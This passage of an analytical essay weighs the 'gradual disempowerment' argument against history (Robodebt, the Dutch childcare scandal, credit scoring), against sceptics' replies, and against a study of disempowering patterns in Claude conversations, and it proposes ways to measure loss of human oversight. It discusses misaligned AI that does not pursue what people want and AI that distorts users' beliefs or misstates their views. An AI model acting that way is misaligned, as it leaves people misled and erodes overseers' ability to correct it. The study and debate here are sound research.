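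In the historical cases, help usually came from another institution. A court case ended Robodebt. When the highest Dutch administrative court failed the parents, journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the case. These institutions had their own staff and did not rely on the system they were challenging. If one language model drafts a refusal of benefits, summarises the appeal for the tribunal and helps a reporter research the story, the agency, the tribunal and the reporter could all miss the same error. Kulveit's reply is therefore strongest if institutions replace their people at the same time or come to depend on the same few models.

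### Disempowerment or concentration of power

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI, which does not reliably pursue what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. His economic objection is that people would still own property even if they earned no wages. Suppose wages make up $60 of every $100 of income, and property owners receive the other $40. If AI does all the work and is paid nothing, the owners receive the whole $100. People without property then have no income, although the total going to humans is unchanged. A 50 per cent tax would raise $50 for them, provided the government still wanted to collect it and share it out.

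Davidson accepts that this would concentrate economic power severely. He doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too, since they are few enough to coordinate and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them. Every historical case is consistent with his view, because any discretion officials lost went to other people, such as system designers, prosecutors or the White House.

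David Duvenaud, a co-author of the original paper, has answered with two historical examples. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see industry coming, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings with absolute power ended up as figureheads. The kings are a poor example of a gradual loss of power, because Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war and his son James II lost the throne in a revolution. In both examples, the gains also went to other people. The aristocrats do show that a well-informed elite can fail to protect its position, which counts against Davidson's confidence in coordination.

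Davidson raises two more objections. The first is that handing decisions to AI might be good for people if the AI served them well, because human officials are often selfish or incompetent. This is a fair point, as the conduct of some officials in these cases shows. The second is that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond. This is doubtful, because gradual harms are also easier to miss, as the Dutch childcare affair showed.

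Someone who has lost her benefits may not care much whether ministers are still in charge. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told Qureshi that both gradual changes and AI-enabled coups could leave a small elite in control of political and economic decisions. One of her remedies is to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

### Sceptics who expect slow change

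The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that technology determines its own effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many steps separate a more capable model from any change in society. A company has to build a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. People can intervene at each step, and even rapid progress in AI does not remove the delays. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost.

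The record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's effects arrive gradually, since American mortgage lenders adopted credit scores almost forty years after the first scorecard. But slow adoption does not make a change easy to reverse, and lenders have kept the scores. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

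Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen harms. In their more recent Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. That weakens their case somewhat, because a chance to intervene does little good unless someone acts on it.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi see even more continuity. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight Institute, 2026) presents AI as one more stage of an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago, and they do not expect even artificial general intelligence to produce a bureaucracy without humans. At the other extreme, *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that AI makes institutions rigid and less legitimate even when people use it as intended, and calls it "a death sentence for civic institutions".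 The withdrawn systems are consistent with the claim about rigidity, but the institutions that used them survived. England's exam regulator, for example, lost much of the public's trust in 2020 but still regulates exams.

### Measuring disempowerment in AI use

Most of this debate concerns the future, but researchers have begun to look for early signs in how people use AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two team members, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also worked on the original argument. The team looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. In one example, a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time has an AI write her comment to the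 planning authority. If the comment misstates her position, she has lost some influence even though her beliefs and values are intact.

The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships or health. Some users sent AI-written messages to partners word for word and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations on which users submitted feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The team could not say why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trains its models on ratings could make the problem worse.

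The study measured potential harm to individuals, because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. It cannot show whether institutions are becoming dependent on AI. An official might approve 500 sensible AI recommendations a day with no false beliefs or regrets, and the transcripts would show nothing wrong, even though the office might no longer be able to work without the system. Sharma and colleagues do not count lost skill as disempowerment unless it affects a person's beliefs, values or actions, and give the example of GPS users who cannot navigate by the stars. That is sensible for a driver, but a benefits office may need the lost skill to discover that the system is wrong.

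### Where history may mislead

The historical systems were probably easier to resist than current AI. Lenders used a scorecard for one question, and it worked the same way until someone revised it. They still needed staff to collect the facts, deal with customers and handle exceptions, and those staff could notice errors and take over again. Unlike any earlier system, AI may eventually do both the official's whole job and much of the work of the people who challenge official decisions, including the lawyer who brings the appeal, the clerk who prepares it and the journalist who writes about it.

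Other differences are reassuring. Lawyers in Idaho spent a great deal of time and money fighting a single formula for home care, and AI could greatly reduce both. Someone who received a Robodebt notice might have found the averaging error in an afternoon with a good AI assistant. An agency can also soften a rule by changing a sentence in a language model's instructions, without redesigning the software. Whether these advantages reach the public depends on who can afford the assistant and whether a court or an agency has to consider its findings.

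The historical cases also cannot confirm the strongest form of the argument, in which everyone loses power, because the systems involved had no goals of their own and could not have held power. The cases are much better evidence about how some people lose influence to others.

### What to watch for

Some observations over the next few years would help to separate the two readings.

| What to measure | Result that favours gradual disempowerment | Result that favours ordinary adjustment |
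|---|---|---|
| Errors planted in the system's advice | Staff catch fewer each year | Staff go on catching them |
| Time from proof of an error to a remedy | Longer as institutions rely more on AI | Steady or shorter |
| A trial week without the system | Few people can do the work | Staff manage, if more slowly |
| Appeals | The model behind the decision also guides the appeal | People or independent systems examine the file afresh |

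Override rates alone are hard to interpret. Suppose staff catch six in ten of a system's mistakes. If an upgrade cuts the mistakes from 100 to 50 per 1,000 cases, correct overrides fall from 60 to 30, even though the staff are as alert as before. Planting known errors measures the share that staff catch, as long as reviewers don't know which cases are tests. Managers would have to correct the planted errors before they harmed anyone. The agency would also have to repeat the test every year, because staff may become less vigilant as they use the system.

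Researchers who measure how long reversal takes need to include systems that are still running. If they count only systems that governments have withdrawn, reversal will look quicker than it is, because the systems that are hardest to reverse will be missing. They should also record what each reversal required, because a minister's decision, a court order and several years spent rebuilding a workforce indicate very different degrees of dependence.

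The trial week is the most direct test of who can still decide without the system. It should include new staff, because the skills of people who learned the job before the system arrived may mask the problem until they retire. If only staff over fifty can assess a claim by hand, the office would pass today but probably fail in fifteen years.

None of these measures shows whether everyone is losing power or a few people are accumulating it. Telling these apart would require observing what happens when a minister or chief executive orders a change against the recommendations of the AI systems. If the change happens as ordered, the people at the top have kept their power. If leaders repeatedly fail to get such orders carried out, even though nobody below them is refusing, that would be evidence for the strongest form of the argument.
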